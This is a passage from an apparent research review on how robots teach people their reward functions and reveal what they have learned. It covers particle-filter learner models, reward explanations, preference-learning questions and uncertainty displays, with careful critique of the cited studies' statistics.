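If a few particles hold nearly all the probability after several updates, the filter resamples. It draws a new set in which the more probable particles appear more often, then shifts the copies slightly at random. This adds new candidate rewards near the most probable ones, whereas the driving study's list of candidates was fixed. If a test answer contradicts almost every particle, resampling isn't enough, so the filter scatters new particles over the side of the reward space that fits the answer.

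To choose the next demonstration, the robot picks 25 widely spaced particles, because neighbouring particles usually predict the same path. It starts with one and keeps adding the particle farthest from those it already has. It then compares its own path with the path a person would expect under each of the 25, as in the 2022 method.

This is a noisy Bayesian learner, since it multiplies a prior by a likelihood that still gives some probability to beliefs that don't fit. It measures misfit by the angle between a belief and a boundary, whereas the driving study's models use the distance between two trajectories. Like τ and λ in that study, κ was not fitted to people. Lee set it to 2 because that seemed to give a good balance of signal and noise.

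### Demonstrate, test, correct

Each lesson covers a few related constraints, such as the upper and lower limits on the cost of mud. The robot demonstrates each constraint, then tests the person on grids that look different from the demonstrations and contain distracting clutter. If the person draws the wrong path, the robot shows it next to the correct one, gives another demonstration aimed at that mistake, and tests them again. If they fail again, the robot gives only tests and corrections until they succeed. This relies on a finding from education research that being tested helps people learn.

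Lee and colleagues recruited 206 people online and kept 204, with 68 in each of three groups. The open-loop group saw only demonstrations, chosen in advance by the 2022 method. The partial-loop group also took tests and saw corrections. The full-loop group received the extra demonstrations and tests as well. In every group, the median total of demonstrations and tests was 11 for the delivery task and 22 for the skateboard task.

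Regret, the reward lost through wrong paths, was measured on six final tests per task. It averaged 0.42 in the open-loop group, 0.29 in the partial-loop group and 0.24 in the full-loop group. The full loop reduced regret by 43% compared with the open loop (p = 0.027, after correcting for the three comparisons between groups). The partial-loop group did not differ significantly from either of the others.

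Most of the benefit came from the skateboard task, where the full loop cut regret from 0.62 to 0.33. The reported averages imply that regret in the delivery task fell only from about 0.22 to 0.15. In that task, an unnecessary step adds 0.21 to regret and an unnecessary mud crossing adds 0.64, so even the open-loop group wasted only about one step per test and had little room to improve.

People did not notice the benefit, and the type of lesson had no significant effect on their ratings of attention, improvement or understanding. In the skateboard task, the partial-loop group rated the lesson lower for ease of use than the open-loop group did (2.64 versus 3.21 out of 5). Several people in the partial-loop group asked for more demonstrations, and the researchers suggest that it may be frustrating to learn that you are wrong without getting further help.

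Two details in Lee's thesis are reasons to treat the main result with some caution. First, the team also scored each answer as right or wrong, as in the earlier studies, and found no significant differences. They then chose regret because it is a finer measure. That is reasonable, but doubling the p-value to allow for two measures would raise it to 0.054. Second, they ran the full-loop condition before the others to find out how long the other lessons should be, so they could not have assigned people at random among all three groups.

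The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the particle filter. The full-loop group practised drawing paths and saw their mistakes corrected, while the open-loop group did neither before the final tests. The partial loop, which had tests and corrections but no extra demonstrations aimed at each mistake, achieved about 70% of the full loop's reduction in regret. A fairer test of the learner model would give two groups the same amount of practice and use the filter to choose the extra demonstrations for only one of them. Narayan's later study doesn't test the filter's effect either, because it did not adapt the demonstrations to each person.

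At the end of each task, Lee asked people to guess the reward weights. Depending on the group and task, only 52% to 59% got all the signs right, meaning they knew which features the robot was seeking and which it was avoiding. Some people may have written costs as positive numbers, but Lee still takes the result to suggest that people don't carry out IRL the way the model assumes. With more feedback, a larger share of people got the signs right in the delivery task but not in the skateboard task, where Lee suspects that people relied more on imitation.

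### Learning which rule a person follows

The particle filter tracks what each person believes but assumes that everyone revises their beliefs in the same way. In Huang's simulations, the driving lessons failed when learners were more cautious than the robot assumed, even by a factor of two. *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction* (Losey and O’Malley, 2019) proposes that the robot work out each person's learning rule while teaching them.

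Write ψ for a learning rule, b(θ) for the person's current belief, and P(a | θ, ψ) for how likely someone with that rule would think the robot's action a is if θ were true. The robot does not know ψ, so it averages over the possibilities to predict the person's next belief:

b_next(θ) = Σ P(ψ) · b(θ) · P(a | θ, ψ) / Z(ψ), summed over ψ,

where Z(ψ) makes each rule's prediction sum to 1. It takes the action that should most increase the person's belief in the truth. It then observes what the person actually believes and raises the probability of the rules that predicted this well.

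In Losey and O'Malley's example, a robot arm reaches for a plate, and a person must guess whether it is going for the plate or a cup. One type of learner understands exaggerated movements best, and the other understands direct ones best. The table shows the probability each type would assign to the plate after one movement, starting from 0.50. It uses the paper's probabilities for movements towards the correct object and assumes the remaining probability is divided equally among the three movements towards the other object.

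| Movement | Prefers exaggerated | Prefers direct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Slightly exaggerated | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Fully exaggerated | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

A robot that assigns equal probability to both types should start with a slight exaggeration, as the robot in the paper did. If the person's belief then rises to 0.86, they probably prefer exaggeration, and the robot can exaggerate fully next time. In simulations with 100,000 users, this robot taught faster than robots that assumed one rule for everyone. After about five movements, it did as well as a teacher that was given each user's rule from the start, even when it began with a wrong guess about which rule was more common.

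Losey and O'Malley also describe a robot that chooses some movements because different types of learner would respond to them differently. These movements teach the person a little less at the time, but they help the robot identify the person's learning rule sooner.

All these users were simulated, and the robot could read their exact beliefs after every movement. It would learn much less from a real person's test answer, because someone who draws the wrong path may have started with an unusual belief, learned little from the last demonstration, or made a careless mistake. The person's true rule must also be among those the robot considers. A robot using the particle filter could apply the same idea by keeping several values of κ and learning which one fits each person.

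### Teaching several people at once

People seem to differ in how firmly they respond to a demonstration. In *Understanding Robot Minds*, Jayaraman, Simmons and colleagues (2024) used data from a closed-loop teaching study to estimate this firmness as the share of the update distribution that lies on the consistent side of a constraint. The share was about 0.70 for novices and 0.81 for proficient learners. The original filter, with κ = 2, also gives a share of 0.70, so its default learner closely resembles a novice. A share of 0.81 corresponds to a κ of about 4.2, roughly twice the default.

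The difference creates a problem when a robot has to teach a team with one set of demonstrations. Jayaraman and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the set. The robot could choose it for the member who knew least or for the one who knew most. It could also use a "common" belief, which combines the constraints from everyone's test answers, or a "joint" belief, which gives each particle the highest probability that any one member's answers support. A fifth method taught each member separately.

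The simulation covered 300 teams of three, with 15 teams for each combination of method and team make-up. Teaching a team together took an average of 7.7 rounds of demonstrations, tests and feedback, compared with 17.1 for teaching the members one after another. Members ended up with about the same knowledge either way. The four group methods did not differ significantly in speed or in how much the teams learned overall.

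The best method depended on who was in the team. All-novice teams learned more when the robot aimed its teaching at an individual's belief, while teams of proficient learners did better when it aimed at a combined belief. A robot would therefore need to estimate its learners' abilities before choosing a method. Real teams might learn quite differently, because the simulated learners never talked to one another and updated their beliefs with the same kind of filter that the teacher used.

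## Stating the reward in words or numbers

In the driving study, the car's reward function is a list of only five weights. A robot with such a list could read it out, and the passenger would have nothing to infer. Demonstrations can fail to convey even the signs of the weights, as they did for many participants in Lee's grid-world study.

But a passenger who has heard the list still doesn't know whether the car will merge ahead or behind. The weights are not all on the same scale, and even if they were, the passenger would have to imagine each manoeuvre, estimate its features, multiply each feature by its weight, and add the results. Lee and colleagues chose to teach by demonstration partly because they expected people to have trouble working out the best behaviour from numerical weights, especially with many features or with features that are hard to define, such as how aggressively a car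 drives.

### Lists, abstractions and examples

Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, argue that explaining rewards well helps people teach a robot faster, because they can understand where it has misjudged what they want. Their 2022 paper, *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, compares many kinds of explanation in experiments. A robot can list its features and weights, give examples of its behaviour, or use abstractions, which group related features together. For instance, a delivery robot with separate penalties for mud, sand and snow could say that it avoids soft ground.

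The experiments varied the number of features in the reward function and measured people's understanding of the reward and their workload, meaning the mental effort a task demands relative to what the person has available. With more features, people understood less and their workload rose. Direct statements of the reward worked well regardless of the number of features, which suggests that people can use them. But explanations that gave all or nearly all of the reward were also associated with higher workload. Abstractions helped people understand the reward better than every other method except direct statements. When the reward was complex, abstractions were also associated with lower workload and better ratings from participants.

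The doctoral thesis *Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) reports experiments that also varied how many tasks people had to do at once. The results pointed to the same trade-off between complete information and workload. Abstractions were a promising compromise, but only if they suited the task and the user. For example, grouping mud and sand as "soft ground" works only if the robot doesn't have to choose between them.

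The thesis also separates two meanings of "understanding a reward". Feature alignment is how closely a person's idea of the features and weights matches the robot's. Policy alignment is how closely the behaviour they would derive from that idea matches the robot's. Direct statements have an advantage on tests of feature alignment because people can repeat what they have just heard, so only a test of behaviour shows whether they can use the information.

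### Compressing a reward function

A designer has to invent abstractions like "soft ground" by hand. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, generate them automatically. The information bottleneck is a method for compressing data while keeping what is needed to predict something else. Here X is what the robot encounters, such as a square on a grid, Y is its reward, and Z is the group that the explanation puts it in. The method looks for the grouping that maximises

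I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z).

I stands for mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity provides about another. I(X; Z) is the complexity of the explanation, and β sets how heavily the method penalises it. A higher β produces an explanation with fewer, broader groups.

In an invented example, a robot crosses four equally common kinds of ground, with rewards of −1 for grass, −2 for gravel, −8 for mud and −9 for water. If the robot sorts these into groups and tells a person only the groups and their average rewards, the person will predict each reward with some error. The average squared error is the explanation's distortion.

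| Explanation | Complexity | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| All ground together | 0 bits | 12.5 |
| Grass with gravel, mud with water | 1 bit | 0.25 |
| Grass with mud, gravel with water | 1 bit | 12.25 |
| Each kind separately | 2 bits | 0 |

Grouping grass with gravel, and mud with water, removes nearly all the error with half the complexity of the full list. Grouping grass with mud is just as complex but almost useless. Both explanations narrow four possible rewards to two, so each keeps one bit about the reward, and mutual information alone can't distinguish them. Distortion can, because it counts a large error as worse than a small one. Sanneman and colleagues therefore used distortion to predict how well people would understand an explanation, and complexity to predict their workload.

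They tested this in two online experiments, each with 45 people after exclusions. In the first, participants had to cross a five-by-five grid whose squares carried rewards between −1 and 1. In one version of the grid, the reward was highest at a single square and fell steadily with distance from it. In the other, the rewards were random. In the second experiment, participants collected coloured samples whose value changed with the amount of blue in their colour, either smoothly or in steps. The explanations were heat maps with between one and eight regions. To vary distortion separately from complexity, the team also made maps that grouped squares or colours by an irrelevant feature, such as a square's horizontal position or the amount of red in a colour.

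Each participant saw one map for each of the two reward functions in their experiment. They then ranked features by importance and drew the best route they could. The route score was

1 − (R(ξ*) − R(ξᴴ)) / (R(ξ*) − R(ξ⁻)),

where ξ* is the best route, ξᴴ the person's route and ξ⁻ the worst possible one. A score of 1 means no regret. Participants also answered a standard set of six questions about workload. The table gives the rank correlations.

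| Reward function | Distortion and ranking | Distortion and route | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, steady | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Grid, random | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Colours, smooth | −0.47 | weak, not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, in steps | −0.40 | weak, not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

Distortion made a large difference to people's routes on the grids. The line fitted to the results from both grids predicts a nearly perfect score with no distortion, and a score of about 0.3 when distortion is about 0.33, as when a map shows the whole random grid as one region.

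The correlations with distortion are not very surprising, because someone who sees a grid divided into vertical strips that have little to do with the reward cannot learn the reward from it. These results mainly confirm that people can read the maps. The link between complexity and workload was harder to predict, but the evidence for it is weaker. It was significant for only one of the four reward functions. The reported p-values for the colours, 0.06 and 0.11, also appear to come from one-sided tests. With 45 people, two-sided tests would give about 0.11 and 0.24. However, the link became significant in both experiments when the team combined each person's two answers and allowed for some people reporting more workload than others.

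A robot could use these results to set a limit on complexity and then choose the explanation with the least distortion within that limit. The method requires the robot's exact reward function, and the exact calculation becomes slow in larger settings. The study also leaves open whether the same measures predict how people respond to sentences or lists of weights.

### From the weights to the behaviour

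In the colour experiment, more accurate maps improved people's rankings but had no detectable effect on their routes. People had to look up each sample on a separate chart and then plan a route through a different grid, whereas the maps in the grid experiment showed rewards on the squares people had to cross. Sanneman and colleagues suggest that the extra lookup step may have weakened the result. They also note that some people found the best route by guessing, which would hide the benefit of a good explanation.

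Planning is hard even for someone who knows every reward, because the number of possible futures grows exponentially with how far ahead a person looks (Shteingart and Loewenstein, 2014, *Reinforcement learning and human behavior*). On a grid with four possible moves at each step, there are more than a million sequences of ten moves. People have to ignore most of them. The review describes an experiment in which people seemed to stop considering a sequence as soon as it led to a large loss.

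This shortcut could produce wrong predictions from correct weights. In the earlier mud example, each step has a penalty of 1 and each mud tile a penalty of 3, and in place B the robot crosses one tile to save 4 steps. A person who knows both numbers but gives up on a route as soon as it reaches mud will predict the detour. A robot using Lee and colleagues' particle filter would conclude that the person overestimates the penalty for mud and give another lesson about it. But the person already knows that penalty and needs to see the total penalty for each route. People may plan differently when they predict a robot's choices instead of making their own, but a teacher that attributes every wrong answer to a wrong belief about the reward can't detect this kind of error.

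### Do numbers help or overwhelm?

Researchers who teach by demonstration disagree about whether earlier work shows that numerical rewards help people. Lee and colleagues cite evidence that people understand a robot better when demonstrations accompany a numerical reward function, while Narayan writes that numerical rewards have proved overwhelming and unintuitive in complex settings. Neither cited source tests exactly the claim it is cited for.

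Lee and colleagues rely on an experiment from *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020), in which a robot had to deliver a package while limiting travel time, collisions and intrusion into private areas. Participants received a list of prices, such as $1 per second of travel, and treated them as their own preferences. They saw the robot's planned route on a map, with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness, and judged whether it was the best available route at those prices. It was the best route in half of the scenarios, and in the rest the robot had planned with different priorities.

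All 99 participants saw a plan and numbers, but the weights they saw were their own, not the robot's. One group of 50 also saw one to three alternative routes, each with a statement of what the robot would gain and lose by taking it and why the robot had rejected it.

A statement that compares the chosen route with a rejected one conveys the same kind of half-space constraint as a demonstration. If the robot says it rejected a route that was 5 minutes shorter because it would add 0.4 expected collisions, then its reward function penalizes a collision at least as much as 12.5 minutes of delay. A viewer who sees only the chosen route has to think of the alternative themselves.

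The alternatives multiplied the odds of a correct judgment by 3.8. The fitted model implies the following accuracy for a typical participant and question, where guessing would give 50%.

| What people saw | Robot shares their priorities | Robot has other priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and numbers | 68% | 44% |
| Plan, numbers and alternatives | 89% | 75% |

Without alternatives, people did slightly worse than chance when the robot had the wrong priorities. They were no less confident in those cases, averaging about 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 4. They lacked a better route to compare with the robot's. Arithmetic was probably not the problem, since they had all passed a test on applying the prices and could use a calculator. Once they saw a better route, they could work out its cost and reject the robot's plan without understanding anything about how the robot chose. The experiment is good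 evidence that people struggle to plan even when they can see the weights, and weaker evidence that the explanations taught them the robot's priorities.

Narayan cites Shteingart and Loewenstein's review for the claim that numbers overwhelm people. The review covers how people and animals learn from rewards they receive themselves, and reports no experiment in which people were told a robot's reward function. Its discussion of planning gives a reason to expect difficulty but does not measure it.

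The evidence doesn't conflict. Sukkerd and colleagues found that alternatives help people who already have numbers. The best support for Narayan's concern comes from Sanneman and Shah, who found that complete information was associated with higher workload and that people had more trouble understanding rewards with more features. But direct statements still worked for the most complex rewards in their experiments, so the numbers were still useful.

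None of these studies tested whether adding the weights to a demonstration improves predictions. Sukkerd and colleagues gave every group numbers, while neither Narayan nor Lee and colleagues told participants the weights. A direct test would show all participants the same demonstrations, tell only half the participants the weights, and ask everyone to predict the robot's route on new grids.

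## A robot arm that asks questions: showing what it has learned while it learns

In the studies so far, the robot had a fixed reward function. When a robot instead learns what its user wants by asking questions, the true weights θ* describe the user's preferences, and the robot's belief about them changes with every answer. The user still has to infer what the robot has understood and when they can stop teaching it.

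In active preference learning, the robot shows a person two or more trajectories, asks which one they prefer, and updates its belief by Bayes' rule. It chooses the trajectories so that it will learn as much as possible from the answer. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, studied what people infer about the robot from these questions. In their example, a robot arm is learning to put away dishes. It already knows where to stack them but not how high above the table to carry them. To find out, it shows one trajectory that stays low and stacks the dishes, and another that stays high to the end and so never stacks them. The robot may learn the right height from the person's choice. But the person has just watched it leave the dishes unstacked, and may conclude that it doesn't know where they go.

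The robot could avoid this by having the second trajectory start high and come down at the end to stack the dishes. The two options would still differ in height, and both would show that the robot has learned where the dishes go.

### How a person reads a question

To choose such questions automatically, the robot needs a model of what people infer from them. The robot's full belief about θ is too complicated to convey directly, so Habibian and colleagues summarise it by the behaviour it would produce. The robot draws possible weights from its belief, works out the best trajectory for each, and measures the features of those trajectories. The summary is

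z* = (μ, σ),

where μ lists the average of each feature and σ lists its standard deviation, or spread. The averages describe what the robot would do if someone put it to work now, and the spreads describe how unsure it is. For the dishes, z* might have an average stacking distance of 0 with a spread of 0, and an average height of 0.5 with a spread of 0.3.

The person can't see z*, but they can see the trajectories in a question Q, which have an average and a spread of their own, μ_Q and σ_Q. The model assumes that people expect the two to match. If the robot's summary were z, the probability of it asking Q would be

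P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − z‖²).

The person starts with a prior over z and multiplies it by this likelihood for each of the last k questions. They forget earlier questions and assume that z stayed the same over the last k.

In an invented example, a person initially thinks the robot is equally likely to be unsure only about height, as in the summary above, or unsure about both features, with an average stacking distance of 0.4 and a spread of 0.4. Each question shows one trajectory at a height of 0.2 that stacks the dishes and another at a height of 0.8. The robot is actually unsure only about height, and the table gives the probability the person ends up assigning to this.

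| Second trajectory | After one question | After three such questions |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the dishes 0.8 away from the stack | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Comes down and stacks the dishes | 0.58 | 0.72 |

This is an approximate observer, like the noisy learners in the driving and grid-world studies, because a poor match makes a summary less likely but never rules it out. The formula has no separate parameter for how sharply people judge, so this depends on the units the designer chooses for the features. Measuring height in centimetres instead of metres would make the modelled person far more responsive to height.

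An exact observer would not need helpful questions. The person knows which questions the robot asked and what they answered, so if they also knew its starting belief and learning rule, and could do the calculation, they could work out its current belief whatever it had asked. Habibian and colleagues use a much simpler model of the person, which leaves out the person's answers.

### Informative and revealing questions

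An informative question maximises I(θ*; q | Q), the mutual information between the person's preferences and their answer q. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) explains that this measure, information gain, replaced an older criterion, the volume of weight space that an answer eliminates, because the older criterion allowed degenerate questions. Information gain also tends to produce questions that are easier to answer.

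A revealing question maximises b(z*), the probability that the modelled person assigns to the robot's true summary after seeing the question. Habibian and colleagues combine the two aims by choosing the question that maximises

I(θ*; q | Q) + w · b(z*).

The weight w sets how much revealing what the robot has learned counts when it chooses a question. When w is zero, the robot chooses questions only to learn, and as w grows, being understood counts for more.

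The paper illustrates a purely revealing question with two trajectories that both stack the dishes, one going from low to high and the other from high to low. Their average height is the same, so the robot learns nothing from the person's choice. If the height feature is a trajectory's average height, this example doesn't fit the model, because the spread σ_Q would be zero and the modelled person would conclude that the robot was sure about height. To look unsure about a feature under this formula, the robot has to show trajectories that differ in it, and those usually teach it something too. Revealing and learning probably conflict more once the robot has learned a good deal. A revealing question then shows two nearly identical trajectories, and the robot learns little from a noisy choice between them.

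Habibian and colleagues prove that a robot using the combined objective gradually shifts towards questions that reveal what it has learned. Their proof assumes that the person's preferences stay fixed and that the person always chooses the trajectory with the higher reward. Each answer then leaves less for later answers to add, the same diminishing returns that Cakmak and Lopes used for teaching examples. The information term therefore shrinks to zero, and only the revealing term still influences which question the robot asks.

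Diminishing returns don't quite prove this conclusion, because a quantity can shrink without reaching zero. Mirenzi and Admoni point out that a learner who picks its own questions gains at most one bit per answer on average, and it reaches that maximum by splitting its remaining belief in half. With perfectly consistent answers and an unlimited supply of trajectories, the robot could keep halving its belief and gain a full bit every time. The proof works if the robot chooses from a finite list of questions, since consistent answers eventually leave nothing more to learn from the list. Noisy answers lead to the same result in practice, because they can't separate weights that are almost identical. A person who changes their mind is a bigger problem, because their answers contradict one another and the robot may have to go back to gathering information.

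### Can people tell what the robot knows?

The team first tested the observer model in an online survey of 50 people. A robot arm moved across a table while learning three preferences: its height, its distance from a ball, and whether it should finish above a bowl. Participants watched six sets of three questions. In half of the sets the robot was unsure only about height, and in the other half it was unsure about both height and distance from the ball. Nobody told participants which sets were which. After each set they rated, from 1 to 5, how well the robot seemed to understand each preference.

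On average, people correctly identified which preferences the robot was unsure about. When it was unsure only about height, they rated its understanding of height lower than its understanding of the other two preferences. When it was unsure about height and the ball, they rated its understanding of both lower than its understanding of the bowl (p < 0.001 for the comparisons in each case).

The survey used only revealing questions, which the robot had chosen with this model. No group saw random or informative questions, and there was no lesson based on a rival model of the observer, as there had been in the driving study. The result therefore shows that people can read these questions but gives little evidence about the formula behind them. A participant who followed the rule "whatever differs between the two clips is what it hasn't learned" would have given the same ratings without comparing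 averages or remembering earlier questions. Participants also rated only how sure the robot was. They were not asked what it had learned, such as whether it now preferred to pass close to the ball or far from it, so half of the summary z* was not tested.

A second survey, also with 50 people, tested whether the robot should reveal one thing at a time. One robot varied height and the ball together in each question, while another varied height in one question and the ball in the next. People understood both about equally well (F(1,49) = 0.20, p = 0.66), though this result doesn't rule out a difference. Habibian and colleagues expect the all-at-once approach to stop working when people have to follow more than three preferences.

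### Simulated users

The team then compared four ways of choosing questions: at random, only to gain information, only to reveal what the robot had learned, and with the combined objective. They simulated 100 users with random preferences, each answering 20 questions, in two settings. One was the arm from the survey, and the other was a car learning its user's preferences about speed, distance from obstacles and position in the lane.

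Simulated users could also answer "I don't know". When two trajectories had equal reward, they gave this answer 46% of the time and chose each trajectory 27% of the time. When one trajectory's reward was two points higher, they chose it 73% of the time and the other 5%.

Users of the robot that asked only informative questions knew no more about its learning than users of the robot that asked at random. The robot that asked only revealing questions learned about as slowly as the random one. The robot that used the combined objective learned as fast as the informative robot and communicated as well as the revealing one. Its users also said "I don't know" slightly less often than those of the informative robot.

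The learning result is meaningful, because choosing clearer questions could easily have slowed the robot's learning. The communication result is close to circular. The simulated users interpreted questions with the same formula that the robot used to choose them, so a robot that maximised their understanding was bound to do well. Huang tested simulated people who reasoned differently from what the robot assumed, whereas Habibian and colleagues varied only the memory length k and the weight w.

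Users who remembered only the latest question never improved their picture of the robot, while those who remembered three of the 20 ended up with about as accurate a picture as the purely revealing robot could give them. Varying the weight w between 0.5 and 1,000 shifted the balance between the two aims, and even at 0.5 the questions revealed more than purely informative ones. The team recommends starting with w = 1 and assuming that people remember at least three questions.

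### Two studies with a real arm

People who teach a real robot have to answer its questions as well as interpret them. In the first of two laboratory studies, 10 people taught a robot arm to stack dishes, mark a target and sort objects onto shelves. They taught each task twice, once with the informative robot and once with the combined one, and answered eight questions each time. Afterwards they rated the robot, then watched it perform what it had learned.

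Participants found the combined robot's questions easier to answer (F(1,78) = 11.12), more revealing, and more focused on particular parts of the task (all p < 0.01). The F values for the last two measures are 10.55 and 27.81, but the paper's text and table assign them in opposite order. Participants' ratings of how well the final behaviour matched their wishes did not differ significantly (p = 0.233), which fits the simulations. The combined robot's questions also moved closer to its learned behaviour over the session, as the proof predicts.

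The p-values are probably too low. A comparison of two robots within a group of 10 people normally has 9 error degrees of freedom, but these tests have 78. The analysis must have treated several ratings from each person as independent, although ratings from one person tend to be similar.

The second study is stronger evidence, because it compared what people believed with what the robot had learned. Ten new participants taught the robot which cup to pick up, which shelf to put it on, and whether to place it at the front or back. The team had secretly prevented the robot from learning the cup preference, whatever people answered. After 12 questions from the informative robot, participants were undecided about all three preferences, including the two it had learned. After 12 from the combined robot, they recognised that it had learned the shelf and the position but not the cup. The difference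 was significant across the three preferences (p < 0.001).

The same people also taught the robot to stack dishes and could stop whenever they thought it was ready to work alone. Judging by its regret, the robot was usually ready after two to four questions. People typically stopped after about six questions with the combined robot, but everyone answered all 12 with the informative robot. One participant changed their preferences several times in a session of only 12 questions, which broke an assumption of the convergence proof and made it unclear when their robot was ready.

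Saving six questions is a practical benefit, but the baseline was easy to beat. The informative robot looks for differences until the end, so its questions never resemble a finished task. A simple alternative would be to ask informative questions and occasionally play the trajectory the robot currently thinks best. The first study already included such a replay at the end of each session. Replaying the trajectory requires no model of the observer, though it would lengthen the session and wouldn't show what the robot was unsure about. Without testing this alternative, we can't tell from these studies whether people need carefully chosen questions or just a regular look at what the robot would do.

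### Telling people what to look at

Some participants in the laboratory said they didn't know which part of a question to judge. If one trajectory stacks the dishes but gets the height wrong, and the other does the opposite, a person who cares about both has to decide which matters more. The robot may then misread the answer. Habibian and colleagues suggest that a question can vary several features when the robot is showing what it has learned, but should vary only one when the robot is trying to learn.

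Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, take a more direct approach: the robot says what it is unsure about. It first learns from demonstrations. Someone who shows it how to carry a cup of coffee may keep the cup well away from a laptop but pay no attention to how close it comes to people. An ordinary learner would treat this as a preference. This robot instead detects which features the demonstrations covered badly and discards what it had inferred about them. It keeps its belief about the well-taught features, and uses a language model to estimate which features are irrelevant to the task. Most of its remaining uncertainty then concerns the neglected features, so the most informative questions are about those.

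Before each question, the robot can also name the neglected feature and ask the person to concentrate on it. It then interprets the answer as though the person had ignored all the other features.

Twelve people tried all four combinations of the corrected starting belief and the spoken cue, answering 10 questions per task. Both changes helped the robot recover the true reward (p < 0.001 for each), and their combined effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects (p = 0.002). The cue made questions easier to answer, reduced workload, and made the purpose of the questions clearer. But participants did not feel better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and they did not significantly prefer the robots that gave cues. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another liked being the one to balance the features.

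A similar problem appeared in Merker and colleagues' simulations. When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, cues helped for the first few questions and then made the learned reward worse. If people judge only distance from the person, their answers give the robot no information about how that distance trades off against keeping the cup level. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the cue as the robot learns, but haven't tested this. In the study with people, the researchers told the robot which feature was neglected, so it couldn't direct anyone's attention to the wrong one.

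A spoken cue conveys the robot's uncertainty with much less guesswork than a pair of trajectories. But participants didn't have to say what the robot knew, and no robot in the study chose its questions to reveal what it had learned. Nobody has yet compared the two methods directly.

### Signals outside the question

A robot can also show its uncertainty through a screen, a headset or its own surface. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) calls these signals explicit, in contrast to the implicit signals people pick up from a robot's behaviour and questions. The review includes an experiment in which 12 people physically corrected a robot arm's movements to teach it to assemble a chair. The robot trained several neural networks on the same corrections and treated disagreement between the networks as a sign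 of uncertainty.

When people had only the robot's movements to judge from, they misread which chair leg it was working on 35% of the time and corrected it for the wrong one. When the robot also displayed its planned positions and its confidence, either on a monitor or through an augmented-reality headset and an inflatable wristband, people taught the intended part in every trial, and the robot learned to assemble the chair more accurately. This suggests that ordinary behaviour is a poor guide to a robot's goal. It isn't direct evidence against revealing questions, because the robot didn't choose its movements to be easy to understand.

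Where a robot displays its uncertainty can affect how efficiently people teach it. In *Wrapping Haptic Displays Around Robot Arms to Communicate Learning*, Alvarez Valdivia, Habibian and colleagues (2022) covered part of a robot arm with a sleeve of plastic pouches that inflate when the robot is unsure. Ten people guided the arm through cleaning tasks, used the signal to find the part of the task it had not learned, and then taught only that part again. Teaching took less time and reduced the robot's uncertainty more with the sleeve than with a percentage on a screen or the same pouches lying on the table (p < 0.05). People were not significantly better at finding the right part with the sleeve than with the screen (p = 0.287), so the sleeve's main advantage may have been that they didn't have to look away from the arm.

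In a follow-up with 12 people, the robot used three separate signals to show which of three features needed attention. People taught faster when all three signals were available at every handhold than when they used the screen, but their demonstrations improved by about the same amount either way. Putting each signal on a different part of the arm worked worse because people had to keep moving their hands to check all three.

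These devices display uncertainty that the robot has calculated. People who judge only from a robot's behaviour can easily be wrong about whether it is learning at all. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots. In several, the robot followed a script or never updated its behaviour, yet its gaze and apparent responsiveness convinced people that it was learning. They exaggerated their demonstrations and changed their timing to suit the robot, but this had no effect. High ratings for transparency are therefore weak evidence that people understand a robot. The cup that the robot could never learn about was a better test of understanding, because participants could get it wrong.

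Even accurate signals may not be worth sending. Losey's *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans* reports a game-theoretic analysis by the same research group. It found that communication is not worthwhile when better teaching would hardly improve the robot's performance, or when people struggle to understand the signal. Short tasks may meet the first condition, because the dish-stacking robot was often ready after two to four questions and the modelled observer needs about three to form an accurate picture of it.

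## Correcting a teacher's mistaken picture of what the robot knows

A teacher who can't tell what a robot has learned may stop too soon or keep explaining something it already knows. A robot arm that asks questions to reveal what it has learned reduces this risk, but its model of the teacher doesn't include the teacher's actions. The teacher's next demonstration is evidence of what they think the robot still has to learn. A robot can use this evidence to look for and correct a particular mistake in the teacher's picture of what it knows.

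To correct a teacher's mistaken picture of what it knows, the robot needs a second-order theory of mind, which is a model of what the teacher believes about the robot's beliefs. A first-order theory of mind covers only what the teacher believes about the world. A pupil uses a second-order theory of mind when they notice that the teacher thinks they are stuck on fractions and say, "I understand fractions, it's decimals that confuse me."

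Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2025), in *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners*, proposed giving this ability to robots that learn from people. They point out that a robot can mislead its teacher if it chooses its remarks only to learn quickly. It may repeat a remark because the answer would still be useful, which makes it seem to have learned nothing since the first time. It may also bring up one pile of cards while the teacher is concentrating on another. The teacher then goes back over earlier material, even though the robot may be closer to the truth than it seems. Dallas and colleagues note that a teacher may not notice even constant learning until the robot's behaviour has visibly changed.

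### A rule that typical examples can't teach

In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) tested the proposal with a virtual learner and a card game. The learner infers a sorting rule instead of a reward function, but it keeps a belief over possible rules just as other robots keep a belief over reward weights. Each card has four features (colour, fill, number and shape), each with three possible values, and a rule uses one of these features. For example, red cards go in bin 1, blue cards go in bin 2, and green cards can go in either.

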